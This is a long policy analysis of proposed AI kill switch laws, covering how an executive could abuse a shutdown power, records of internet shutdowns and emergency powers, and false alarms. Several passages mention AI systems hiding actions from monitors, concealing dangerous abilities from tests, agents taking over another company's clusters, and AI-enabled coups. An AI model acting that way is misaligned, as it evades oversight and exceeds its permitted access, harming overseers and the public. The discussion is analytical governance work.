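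Christiano would probably slow AI development now, until governments and companies have the security and governance to stop it later. Slowing development is a much bigger decision than building a switch. In the meantime, governments could make any shutdown faster by preparing answers to the questions that CSET says an order depends on: where the incident is coming from, which method would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that method and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. For large domestic clusters, a government could collect much of this by keeping a register of the sites, their tenants, their backup power and a person on duty at each site who can switch off the machines.

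## How could a future authoritarian executive abuse the power?

In 2026 a federal judge found that the US government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government had no kill switch, so it used procurement law. A president with the same grievance and a kill switch could have done the company more damage, perhaps without issuing an order.

The executive is the part of government that carries out the law. In the United States, it is the president and the officials who answer to the president. An executive can act in an authoritarian way even if the country is not a dictatorship. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarianism, covers authoritarian practices, such as internet shutdowns and bans on news and social media platforms, under any type of government.

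Sastry and colleagues think governments can use compute to make AI safer, but they also warn generally about central control. They describe control over computation today as "fairly widely distributed". A central authority over the largest clusters would give fewer people control of an increasingly important economic and political resource. Sastry and colleagues cite historical research linking centralised power to the suppression of dissent, entrenched inequality and poor economic decisions.

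The paper also points out that a few companies already dominate chip supply and large data centres, apparently without using that position for political ends. A government switch would put a single decision-maker, who has political opponents, above all of these companies. The paper doesn't work out how that person might use the switch against those opponents, but the proposed laws suggest several ways.

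### Stopping one company and sparing another

The simplest abuse is selective enforcement. Suppose two developers each report that an AI agent has hidden its actions from a monitor. One developer's chief executive has donated to the president's campaign, and the other's has criticised the president on television. The secretary of homeland security orders the critic's company to shut down its model and takes no action against the donor's company.

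The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary issue an order against a critic's company after an incident but not against a donor's, because it says the secretary "may" issue an order and never requires one. The U.S. House of Representatives text also requires a report to Congress only when the secretary issues an order, so nobody has to explain why the donor's model is still running. The critic could argue unequal treatment in court, but it would need evidence of the donor's incident, and the Act exempts companies' nonpublic reports from freedom-of-information requests.

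To shut down a critic's clusters, the executive needs a loyal secretary, a genuine incident and a switch that can single out one company. Because the executive doesn't need to lie, the abuse is hard to prove. A judge who looked only at the critic's case might find the order reasonable.

The request could also come from the favoured company. Heim and colleagues expect central control of compute to tempt companies into regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve its own interests, and to give officials more opportunities for corruption. A company that wanted its rival's customers could search for faults in the rival's model and report each one to a friendly official. The regulator couldn't ignore these reports, because some would be accurate and useful.

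### Winning concessions without an order

An official may get more from threatening to use the switch than from using it. Suppose an official phones a developer's chief executive to say that the department is reviewing an incident. Neither of them mentions a shutdown, but later in the call the official asks whether the company still needs its ban on using its models for domestic surveillance.

The company can estimate what refusing might cost. Take a developer that states a revenue run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models lasted 18 days, and a total halt of that length would interrupt about $2.3 billion of this developer's sales. If the company thinks there is a one-in-four chance of such a halt, the expected cost is about $580 million. On these figures alone, giving up anything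 worth less than that would be cheaper than refusing.

The expected cost of an 18-day halt falls if the threat is less likely or affects fewer products.

| Chance that the official carries out the threat | All sales stop | One-fifth of sales stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 4 | $580 million | $116 million |
| 1 in 20 | $116 million | $23 million |
| 1 in 100 | $23 million | $5 million |

The $580 million is an upper bound on the sales the company would expect to lose during the halt. A real order might cover only one or two models, as the June controls did, and the company could still earn money from the others. Customers who had paid for a year might not get refunds, and some would return after the halt to do the work they had postponed. The company would also spend less on running its models. The calculation leaves out the sales lost if customers never come back, which could exceed the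 losses from the halt itself.

Threatening even the smaller losses would secure a lot of cooperation. A company that wouldn't give up its surveillance policy to avoid losing $23 million might still drop a lawsuit, dismiss an outspoken employee or make its chatbot more polite about the president. The official can also make another demand next month, since repeating the threat takes no effort.

But the threat works only if the company believes the state could stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum fines for defying an order would total $360 million over 18 days, much less than the $2.3 billion in sales, so the developer would be financially better off if it kept running and paid the fines. The threat becomes much stronger if officials expect a judge to enforce the order quickly, or if they have a state-operated switch that works without the company's help.

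The threat may work without anyone outside the company finding out. Under the Act, the notice to users, the report to Congress and the right to go to the appeals court all depend on an order, so a threat made by telephone triggers none of them. The company also has a reason to keep quiet, because customers might leave if they knew its service was at risk, and it can present the concession as an ordinary change of policy. If a year passed with no orders, the public couldn't tell whether officials had been restrained or every threatened company had complied.

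Governments can already threaten companies with investigations, lost contracts and export controls. Anthropic negotiated new commitments to the government while Fable was offline. A kill switch would also let a government threaten every large developer with a shutdown, even one that sold nothing to the government and had no foreign users.

### Cutting off critics, journalists and courts

An executive could also target the company's users. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the secretary identifies as risky. The power to suspend use patterns could be the most useful for censorship. Suppose a newspaper is using an AI model to search 200,000 leaked government documents. An official could describe bulk uploads of government files as a security risk and order the company to block them. The order would prevent every newsroom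 from using the company's model to search the leaked files, and it wouldn't have to name a journalist.

A short interruption could be enough to affect an election. Suppose the secretary suspends an opposition party's account on the Thursday before a Tuesday election. Even if the company asks that afternoon for the decision to be reconsidered, the secretary has five days to answer and can wait until election day. The appeals court might act sooner, but the Act lets only the company appeal, and the company might not want to fight the government over one customer.

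Courts could be vulnerable in the same way. A judge's staff might be using an AI system to work through a large case against the government and lose access to it halfway through. The court could still hear the case, but more slowly, and delay often helps the side that wants to keep things as they are.

The Act's inspection powers create another danger. After an order, a company must preserve its telemetry, the records a system produces about its own operation. Officials can use those records and on-site inspections to check that the company has complied, and the secretary can subpoena documents. Depending on what the company stores, officials could learn who was using the model and what they were asking it. Sastry and colleagues raise a similar concern about monitoring compute, because people use computers for so much of their lives that records of computing can expose private information.

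This abuse requires control over individual accounts, which usually only the developer has. A switch that cuts off a whole data centre would work poorly for silencing one newspaper, because it would also cut off thousands of other customers, including some of the executive's supporters. A switch for individual accounts would cause the least disruption in a real emergency, but that also makes it the easiest to use against critics without a public outcry.

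For now, most journalists and judges could keep working without AI, or download a model and run it themselves. Losing access will matter more if they come to depend on systems that only a few companies can provide.

A kill switch would usually add little to the power of an established dictatorship, which can already use its police and courts to arrest an editor. The danger is greater in a country whose leader has authoritarian aims but doesn't yet control the police or the judges. To jail an editor, that leader needs officers to make the arrest, a prosecutor to bring charges and a judge to go along with it, and any of them can refuse or tell the press. Cutting off the editor's access to AI would require only one official and a company that obeys.

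The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has argued that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional", according to a response by DiNapoli (2026). If he is right, a tool that lets a president depend on fewer people can weaken the limits on the office without any change in the law. *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes a similar effect in surveillance, where AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of watching a population.

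An authoritarian executive could abuse a state-operated switch more easily than a power to order shutdowns. A shutdown order has to go through a company's staff, who can refuse it, leak it or call a lawyer. With a state-operated switch, the government can shut down a cluster without involving them.

### Declaring a false emergency

Most of the proposed powers can be used only in an emergency, so an executive that wants to use them needs one. The abstract of Rozenshtein's talk *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Law and Technology Workshop, 2025) lists five ways AI could concentrate power in the executive, the first being that the president will probably gain broad emergency powers to deal with AI crises. In a later Lawfare essay, Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Winter expect governments to rely more on emergency powers because AI-driven security threats move so fast. They present their wider claim,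 that AI will strengthen the executive unless policy prevents it, as a hypothesis.

An executive who wanted a false emergency would take less risk by exaggerating a real incident than by inventing one, because the company could produce logs showing that an invented incident never happened. The AI Kill Switch Act defines a loss of control so broadly that an official could pick a minor example from a developer's records, call it a national emergency and say that the details are classified.

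Concealment by an AI system also counts as an incident, and a company would find an accusation of it very hard to disprove. Suppose the secretary says that a model is hiding a dangerous ability. The company replies that its tests have found no such ability, but a model that was hiding it successfully would produce the same results. Researchers take this possibility seriously, so the claim wouldn't sound absurd, and most of the public would have no way to judge it.

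The Act excludes incidents that occur during tests, so officials couldn't provoke a model into misbehaving in a government laboratory and then use the result to shut it down. But government agencies also use commercial AI in their ordinary work. The Act counts goals unintended by either the "developer or operator", and an agency might argue that it is the operator. The agency could then report an incident that only its own staff had seen.

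An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that the Act gives the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), through which the secretary would act, too much discretion over what counts as a frontier AI risk. Officials may need that discretion for a day or two, because nobody knows exactly what the first truly dangerous case will look like. After that, there is much less reason to let them judge their own evidence.

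A false emergency requires more cooperation than selective enforcement does. The two officials the secretary must consult can't veto the order, but they may learn that the emergency is false, and they could resign or talk to Congress. To avoid that, a president would first have to fill all three offices with loyal people.

### Keeping the emergency going

An executive could abuse the power by keeping a shutdown order in force after a real emergency has ended. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act have no end date, so the secretary can extend one by doing nothing. The shutdown also makes it harder for the company to show that the danger has passed, because it can't collect evidence that the model now behaves safely in ordinary use while the model is off. The secretary can also keep asking for more tests.

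A time limit on shutdown orders would help, but an official could get around a weak one. If orders lasted 30 days, the secretary could issue another on the thirtieth day, citing a different incident at the same company. If the chips instead ran on licences that expired, the official wouldn't need a new incident, because the chips would stay off until the authority chose to renew the licences.

The company could run out of money before it won in court. If it rented 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour and still had to pay while they were idle, it would owe $4.8 million a day, or $432 million over 90 days. A very large developer might survive that, but a smaller one might have to sell itself, perhaps to a company the executive preferred. If a court later ruled the order unlawful, it could let the developer restart, but the developer's staff and customers might have left by then.

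A long emergency can also become normal. If inspectors have been in every large data centre for a year, removing them may look risky, and any official who proposed it could be blamed for the next incident. The next president might keep the power too. In a lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI, Rozenshtein points out that every administration since Gerald Ford's, Democratic or Republican, has argued for expansive executive authority. A legislature that trusts the current president with a switch should therefore expect it to pass to later presidents it doesn't trust.

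### Leaving the executive with the only advanced AI

In the most extreme abuse, the executive would shut down all advanced AI in the country except its own or that of one obedient company. It would then have an advantage over its opponents that no earlier government has had.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025) argue that a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to plan political strategy, produce propaganda and find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. This could help a leader gradually dismantling a democracy or officers attempting a traditional coup. In the extreme case, one person could have millions of superintelligent systems helping them seize power.

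Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the country, and they can refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which cites the same researchers, argues that this need could disappear if AI systems that obeyed the dictator performed the key functions of the state. Automated armed forces could make coups more likely. People at the companies that built those forces could attempt one. So could a sitting leader who wanted to escape the limits on the office, which political scientists call a self-coup.

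These are predictions, and they depend on AI that could run much of an army or a civil service, which no government has yet. But governments have begun to use advanced models in some of this work. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites reports that Claude was involved in the American raid to capture Venezuela's president and helped with targeting in the conflict with Iran. Forethought also points out that parts of the US government will have access to some frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. It thinks that government use of AI without proper oversight could ultimately lead to a coup.

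A 30-day head start is temporary, but a kill switch could extend it by stopping everyone else. Suppose five developers have equally capable systems, and the useful work each system can do doubles every six months. If the government halts four of the developers for a year, the fifth ends the year with a system that can do four times as much as any rival's. It might pull further ahead by renting the idle chips. If each developer had 100,000 chips and the favoured one rented half of its rivals' chips, it would have 300,000 to use.

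A kill switch could increase an executive's power relative to opponents by depriving them of AI that the executive still has. An AI system that can find legal loopholes is much more useful to a president if the opposition's lawyers don't have one. The same is true of a system that writes propaganda, if journalists have lost the tools they would use to expose it. The executive would first need a willing company or a government project to supply advanced AI, because switching off four companies doesn't improve the fifth one's model.

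If an executive halted the rivals of a favoured developer, that developer could keep its lead after the halt ended. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how companies or countries might turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance, for example by using their influence to shape regulation. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary has to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. The favoured developer could lobby for definitions that included its rivals but exempted itself.

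The Act alone probably wouldn't be enough for this plan, because it barely covers training. The four stopped companies would lose their customers but could keep improving their models until they ran out of money. The executive would need a broader power that also covered development, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act. Supporters of a kill switch have a good reason to want that power, since a dangerous model is easiest to stop during training, but it could also leave one developer alone at the frontier.

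The plan would also be difficult in other ways. The government could not hide the shutdown of four of the country's largest AI companies, whose customers would include banks, state governments and probably the executive's own supporters. It would need a convincing emergency and would have to sustain it for months. Foreign developers would keep operating, and people could still run models whose weights they had already downloaded.

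An executive who shut down every advanced AI but one would also be taking a risk. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system could overturn any existing political or military authority. An engineer or a hacker might install a backdoor, a hidden way to take control of the system. If the company that built the remaining AI, or somebody at the company, turned against the government, the executive would have no defense against it. A cautious leader might prefer to keep several developers running and threaten all of them.

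### Could the switch stop an executive's own misuse of AI?

Some of these dangers seem to be reasons to have a kill switch. If a president began using AI to spy on opponents or plan a coup, somebody could switch the AI off. The clusters running it would be as easy to find and as quick to stop as any others.

A kill switch fails as a safeguard against the executive's misuse of AI if the executive controls it, because the person who would have to use it is either the one misusing the AI or someone that person can dismiss. A homeland security secretary who ordered the president's own AI to shut down could be dismissed within the hour, and the next secretary could withdraw the order. The officials best placed to detect the misuse would probably also work for the president.

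The legal definitions would make it even less likely. An agency that ran a model on its own machines for its own purposes would earn no revenue from the model, so the agency would fall below the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold. A model that helped a president plan a coup would also be doing what its operator wanted, so there would probably be no covered incident.

A company-held switch would be a little better. If the government used a model through the developer's cloud service, the developer could refuse to continue. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons shows that a company may resist. But Anthropic also gave evidence that it couldn't shut down a model the Pentagon had already deployed. If the state also had a switch, the president could respond to a refusal by threatening the rest of the company's business.

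An executive with sole control could leave its own AI running and switch off the systems that a court, a legislature or a newspaper might use to find out what the executive was doing. To protect people against the government's misuse of AI, somebody outside the executive would need the authority and the means to stop the government's clusters without the executive's help. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act gives anyone that power.

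## What does the record of other emergency powers show?

No government has yet used a kill switch on AI clusters, so nobody knows how often officials would abuse one. But governments have long had similar powers over communications, factories, trade, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Officials have abused some of these powers often and others hardly at all. The difference seems to depend on who decides, whether outsiders can check the reason for an order, and whether the order expires automatically.

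### Egypt's internet shutdown

Large protests against Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, began on 25 January 2011. Shortly after midnight on 28 January, the country's main internet providers withdrew the routes that other networks use to reach Egypt, and most of the country was offline within minutes. The government had ordered a few companies to disconnect, and Vodafone, which ran a mobile network there, said Egyptian law obliged it to obey. One smaller provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for three more days.

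Service returned on 2 February, and Mubarak resigned nine days later. No court or legislature intervened while the country was offline. That May, an Egyptian court fined Mubarak and two members of his government 540 million Egyptian pounds, then about $90 million, for the economic damage. A higher court cancelled the fine in 2018.

### India's written procedure

India is a better test of legal safeguards, because officials there have to follow a written procedure. Rules issued in 2017, and replaced by similar ones in 2024, allow the top official in the national or a state home department to suspend telecom services in a public emergency or for public safety. In urgent cases a less senior official can act, but needs confirmation within 24 hours. A committee of senior civil servants, with no judges or opposition politicians, reviews the order within days. Since 2020 an order can last at most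 15 days, but officials can issue another when it runs out.

In January 2020 India's Supreme Court ruled on an internet shutdown in Kashmir that began the previous August. It held that officials must publish their shutdown orders, that suspensions must be proportionate, and that indefinite suspensions are unlawful. But the court left the government to review its own restrictions, and high-speed mobile internet did not return to all of Kashmir until February 2021, 18 months after the shutdown began.

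India had 69 shutdowns in 2017 and 134 in 2018, the first full year under the rules, according to The Indian Express' *India recorded 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, highest among democracies*. Unrest or better monitoring might explain the increase, but the rules didn't prevent it. The count fell to 108 in the year of the court's ruling, rose to 116 in 2023 and dropped to 65 in 2025. The procedure may have done some good, since people can challenge a published order. But it has not made shutdowns rare, and India accounts for 920 of the 2,102 recorded worldwide since 2016.

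### How common are internet shutdowns?

*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. Rosson and Anthonio work for Access Now, a digital rights group that campaigns against shutdowns. Myanmar had 95, India 65, Pakistan 20, Russia 19 and Iran 11. The table gives the circumstances of the main groups of shutdowns, and a shutdown can appear in more than one row.

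| Circumstances | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| School and university exams | 11 | 6 |

These are Access Now's categories, and governments often describe their reasons differently. Authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns during protests. When they did, they usually cited national security or public safety, although most of these protests were against the government or led by opposition parties. Exam shutdowns are meant to stop cheating, and Sudan cut mobile internet nationwide for exams in July 2025, during a civil war.

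The total is a rough measure because it includes blocks on single apps as well as full blackouts. Rosson and Anthonio also count each exam period once, so Iraq's six exam shutdowns represent 36 nationwide interruptions and 16 more in Iraqi Kurdistan. Outside forces imposed 18 of the 313 shutdowns across a border.

Some internet shutdowns are short, such as Tanzania's five-day blackout around its October 2025 election. Togo slowed its internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day for more than two months. But 75 shutdowns continued from 2025 into 2026, and Rosson and Anthonio (2026) warn in *Deliberately forgotten* that indefinite shutdowns are increasing each year.

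Courts and international bodies have rarely stopped an internet shutdown in time. The UN Human Rights Council condemned deliberate disruption of internet access in 2016 (Internet Society, 2026). The number of countries with shutdowns has since risen from 28 to 52, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. In 2022 the UN's human rights office found that shutdowns rarely meet the standards of legality, necessity and proportionality (allAfrica, *UN Warns of Rising Internet Shutdowns As Digital Blackouts Spread Worldwide*, 2026). A West African regional court ruled in 2025 that Senegal had acted unlawfully, but Senegal had restored access about two years earlier.

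These figures count only the times governments used the power and omit the times they held back. Most governments could probably order their telecom companies to disconnect people, yet Access Now recorded no shutdown in roughly three-quarters of the world's countries in 2025. The record is strong evidence that governments facing war or mass protest will misuse such a power, but weaker evidence about what a stable democracy would do. India is the main reason not to dismiss this record when considering democracies.

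### Section 706 and the American "internet kill switch"

The United States has had a similar power for decades. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. Congress extended the power to wire communications in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, but only for a war or the threat of one. The president does not need a judge's approval, but the government must compensate the owners. The power over wire communications lapses six months after the war or threat ends, and Congress can end it sooner.

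Franklin Roosevelt's administration used section 706 during the Second World War to control radio, and it closed amateur stations. The section's wording about wires could plausibly cover the internet, but no president has used it to shut the internet down. Presidents have left this broad power almost unused for eighty years, although they may have had little to gain from closing networks that their own government and economy relied on.

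In June 2010 senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. The bill would have let the president declare a cyber emergency, during which a new federal cybersecurity office could order emergency measures at critical infrastructure companies. The measures had to be the least disruptive feasible and would have lapsed after 30 days unless officials renewed them. A Senate committee added a 120-day limit that only Congress could extend. The AI Kill Switch Act has no comparable time limit.

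Critics called the bill an "internet kill switch". The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the president a broader power and that their bill would narrow it. Lieberman weakened that defence when he told CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in wartime and that America needed the same ability.

The committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it. Fear of a kill switch hurt it, as did businesses' objections to new security rules and competition from other committees' bills. In February 2011, just after Egypt's shutdown, the sponsors tried again with a version that included a right to go to court and a ban on using the bill to shut down the internet. That version also failed. Congress left section 706 as it was, so the critics had defeated a time-limited power while an older, vaguer one stayed in force.

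### The steel seizure

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. A strike was due to begin within hours, and Truman said a halt in production would endanger American troops. The companies' managers kept running the mills, but on the government's behalf. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which neither approved nor stopped it.

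The companies sued at once. A federal judge ruled against the government after three weeks, but an appeals court suspended his order the next day. The Supreme Court heard the case in May, and on 2 June it ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no authority to take the mills. He returned them immediately, 55 days after the seizure began.

The ruling is the best example of a court stopping an American president in an emergency, but it depended on the lack of a statute authorizing the seizure. Truman didn't claim to have one, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson explained in a separate opinion that a president's authority is greatest when Congress has granted it and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. A president who halted AI clusters without a statute would be in Truman's position,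 but a kill switch law would give the president the strongest legal footing Jackson described. A company could then mainly argue about whether the facts justified the order.

Jackson also warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The use of emergency economic powers since then gives some support to this.

### Emergencies that last for decades

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate transactions involving foreigners after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. It is the basis of most American sanctions. Congress passed the act in 1977 to limit presidents, after investigators discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, 2024).

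The limits have not kept emergencies short. By September 2025, presidents had declared 77 emergencies under IEEPA, and 46 were still in force, according to an update by Casey and colleagues. These emergencies often last nearly a decade. Each one lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal requires only a notice to Congress and the public. President Jimmy Carter declared the first in November 1979, after Iranians took American embassy staff hostage, and President Trump renewed it in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*.

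An emergency can last for years without being an abuse. Congress has often told presidents to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for sanctions, and hostility between the United States and Iran outlasted the hostage crisis. Presidents have also ended some emergencies within a few years. According to the Brennan Center, the one over Panama lasted two years and the one over Haiti three. But presidents chose to end them, and Congress has had little success in ending emergencies itself.

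Originally, the two houses could end an emergency by majority vote, and the president couldn't block them. The Supreme Court ruled that method unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada. Overriding a veto would take 66 of the 99 senators voting, 15 more than supported the resolution. The House passed its own resolution in February 2026, but Trump would probably veto it if it reached him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs*.

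Presidents also find new uses for old emergency laws. No president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs before 2025, when Trump used it to tax imports from almost every country. In *Trump far outpaces predecessors in calling national emergencies*, Yourish and Smart counted nine national emergencies that he declared in the first seven months of his second term and used to justify hundreds of actions on immigration, trade and energy.

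### When courts have limited IEEPA

Courts have sometimes blocked emergency orders before they took effect. In August 2020 Trump used IEEPA against the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat. The following month one federal judge blocked the WeChat ban because it probably violated the First Amendment. Another blocked a ban on new TikTok downloads because IEEPA exempts personal communications and "informational materials". President Joe Biden withdrew both orders in 2021. If the government used IEEPA against an AI company, the company could argue that the exemption covers its chatbot. A new kill switch law would contain the same exemption only if Congress included it.

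The tariff case took much longer. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but suspended their rulings during the appeals, so importers kept paying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The ruling came on 20 February 2026, more than ten months after Trump announced the worldwide tariffs. By then the government had collected over $130 billion under IEEPA, and it imposed replacement tariffs under another law within hours, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

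Trump told Congress that he was extending the emergency over trade deficits beyond 2 April 2026, according to a copy of the Congressional Record on congress.wiki (2026).

The ruling would do little to help a company facing a ban. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished taxing from IEEPA's other powers, such as the power to "prevent or prohibit" transactions, and left those other powers intact. Chief Justice John Roberts added that even in an emergency a president needs clear permission from Congress for a measure this important, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. A kill switch statute would supply that permission anyway.

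### Powers that officials have rarely abused

Regulators ground aircraft, shut down reactors and halt share trading, and critics more often accuse them of acting too late than of punishing opponents. A sample of only internet shutdowns and emergency declarations would leave out these cases and make every shutdown power look dangerous.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground every aircraft of one model. It grounded Boeing's 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people. Many other countries had grounded the plane first. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, once Boeing had changed the flight-control software and the FAA had approved new pilot training. The order lasted 20 months, but it was clear what Boeing had to fix, and regulators abroad checked the work for themselves.

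Nuclear regulation is closer to the AI case, because a reactor is a large, expensive site that usually belongs to a private company. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant restarted two years later under new management. The commission has up to five members, and no more than three can belong to one party. This protection against one-party control may be weaker now, since President Trump dismissed a commissioner in June 2025 without giving a cause.

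The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days. In the 1970s it kept one company's shares suspended for more than a year by issuing one order after another. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC couldn't keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. The SEC misused the power, although it seems to have wanted to protect investors. The case shows that even a well-meaning agency can get around a time limit by renewing its own orders. A court can enforce the limit, but in this case the ruling came years after the suspension ended.

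| Power | Who could act | Trigger | How long it lasted | Who stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt's shutdown, 2011 | The government, by order to companies | Mass protests | Five days | Nobody outside the government |
| India's shutdowns | Senior home department officials | Public emergency or public safety | Up to 15 days per order, renewable | Courts set limits but seldom restore service |
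| Section 706 | The president | War or, for radio, any national emergency | The Second World War | No later use to stop |
| Steel seizure, 1952 | The president, without a statute | A strike in wartime | 55 days | The Supreme Court |
| IEEPA | The president | An unusual threat from abroad | Often nearly a decade | Usually a later president, sometimes a court |
| Grounding of the 737 MAX | The FAA | Two crashes | 20 months | The FAA, after Boeing's changes |
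| SEC trading suspensions | The SEC | Protection of investors | Ten business days, once renewed for over a year | The Supreme Court, years later |

### What carries over to compute

Egypt's shutdown took minutes because a few companies carried most of the country's traffic. Few companies own AI clusters too, so a government could halt most of them with a small number of orders. But it would face stronger opponents than the Egyptian public. The steel companies had lawyers in court within hours, and a large AI developer could do the same, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon. Unlike the Egyptian public, a company can also choose to settle quietly if that is cheaper.

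Governments usually shut down the internet to stop people organising or to hide violence. Rosson and Anthonio found that 70 of the shutdowns in 2025 coincided with killings, torture or other grave abuses. These motives mostly don't apply to compute, because halting a cluster wouldn't stop a protester from filming the police or telling friends where to meet. But an official with a grievance against an AI company or its customers would still have a motive to halt one. The public might also object less, because an internet blackout affects almost everyone, while people who don't use the stopped model may hardly notice.

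The evidence on duration applies more directly to AI kill switches. India's internet shutdown orders, decades of IEEPA renewals and the SEC's trading suspensions all show that a time limit is weak if the office that issued an order can also extend it.

Emergency powers over aircraft and reactors are the most hopeful comparison, but AI doesn't yet meet the conditions that have kept those powers from being misused. Engineers from rival companies and other countries can examine a faulty flight-control system and agree on whether a repair works, but they have no equally reliable test for hidden dangerous abilities in an AI model. Until such a test exists, judges and the public would have to take much of the government's case for a shutdown on trust, as they usually do when a president declares a threat to national security.

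## What could go wrong without any intent to abuse it?

Even an honest official could halt a harmless model by mistake. A hacker or a software fault could also cause a shutdown that no official wanted. A halt that officials order for good reasons can still hurt people who rely on the model.

### How many alarms would be real?

Real emergencies should be rare, so most alarms could be false even if the detector is good. Suppose a real emergency happens once in ten years, and a detector catches 95 per cent of real emergencies but wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1 per cent of ordinary days. Over ten years, or about 3,650 ordinary days, it would raise an average of 3.65 false alarms and 0.95 real ones, so only about one alarm in five would be real.

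The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common emergencies are, which nobody knows. It would be about 72 per cent with one emergency a year, but only about 2.5 per cent with one a century.

The false-alarm rate in the example is also a guess. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published figures for how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for an AI training run. Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only in data centres whose owners cooperate. Recognising a dangerous model is probably much harder. A detector that was wrong on 5 per cent of ordinary days would raise about 180 false alarms in ten years.

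A second check can remove most false alarms. Suppose a team of engineers examines each alarm for six hours, and confirms 90 per cent of the real emergencies that reach it and 5 per cent of the false alarms.

| Average over ten years | Halt on the first alarm | Halt after a second check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halts in a real emergency | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Halts on a false alarm | 3.65 | 0.18 |
| Share of halts that are justified | 21% | 82% |
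| Share of real emergencies missed | 5% | 14.5% |
| Added delay | None | Six hours |

The six hours could matter a great deal, since OpenAI's agents took over several of Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours. The check helps much less if the engineers rely on the same evidence as the detector. If they confirmed half of the false alarms because of a faulty log, only about a third of the halts would be justified.

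Barnett and Scher ask how to balance false alarms against missed emergencies. The right balance probably differs between training and inference. If one alarm in five is real, halting immediately is worthwhile when it would prevent at least five times as much damage in a real emergency as each halt causes. Stopping 50,000 training chips for a day costs $2.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the halt would have to prevent only about $12 million of damage in a real emergency. An official can reasonably stop a training run before investigating, but needs much stronger evidence to stop a model that hospitals are using.

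### The switch as a target

A remote shutdown mechanism gives attackers a new target. *Who controls the off switch?* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2010) made this argument about electricity meters. Utilities were starting to install hundreds of millions of smart meters that they could switch off remotely. They wanted the remote switch mainly to move customers who didn't pay their bills to prepayment without visiting their homes.

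Before smart meters, anyone who wanted to black out a country had to attack power stations, substations or transmission lines, which were increasingly well defended. With smart meters, an attacker could take over the central control system and use it to cut the supply at every meter. The attacker could then change the meters' cryptographic keys so that the utility couldn't turn them back on, and electricians would have to bypass them by hand. Some homes might have no power for weeks, and people would die from cold or from the failure of medical equipment. A software fault could cause the same blackout without any attacker.

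Anderson and Fuloria were warning about a design, not reporting an actual attack, but much of their reasoning applies to AI clusters. Today, anyone trying to halt all of a country's frontier AI would have to break into several companies separately. If one government console could stop every large cluster, one break-in might be enough.

Chips that need a renewed licence could also stop working if the licensing system fails. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip, each blocking part of the chip's work unless it has a current licence. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key that signs the licences, the chips would be permanently disabled. Petrie suggests keeping several encrypted backups in different places, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. A network failure could also stop the chips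 by preventing renewal, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days.

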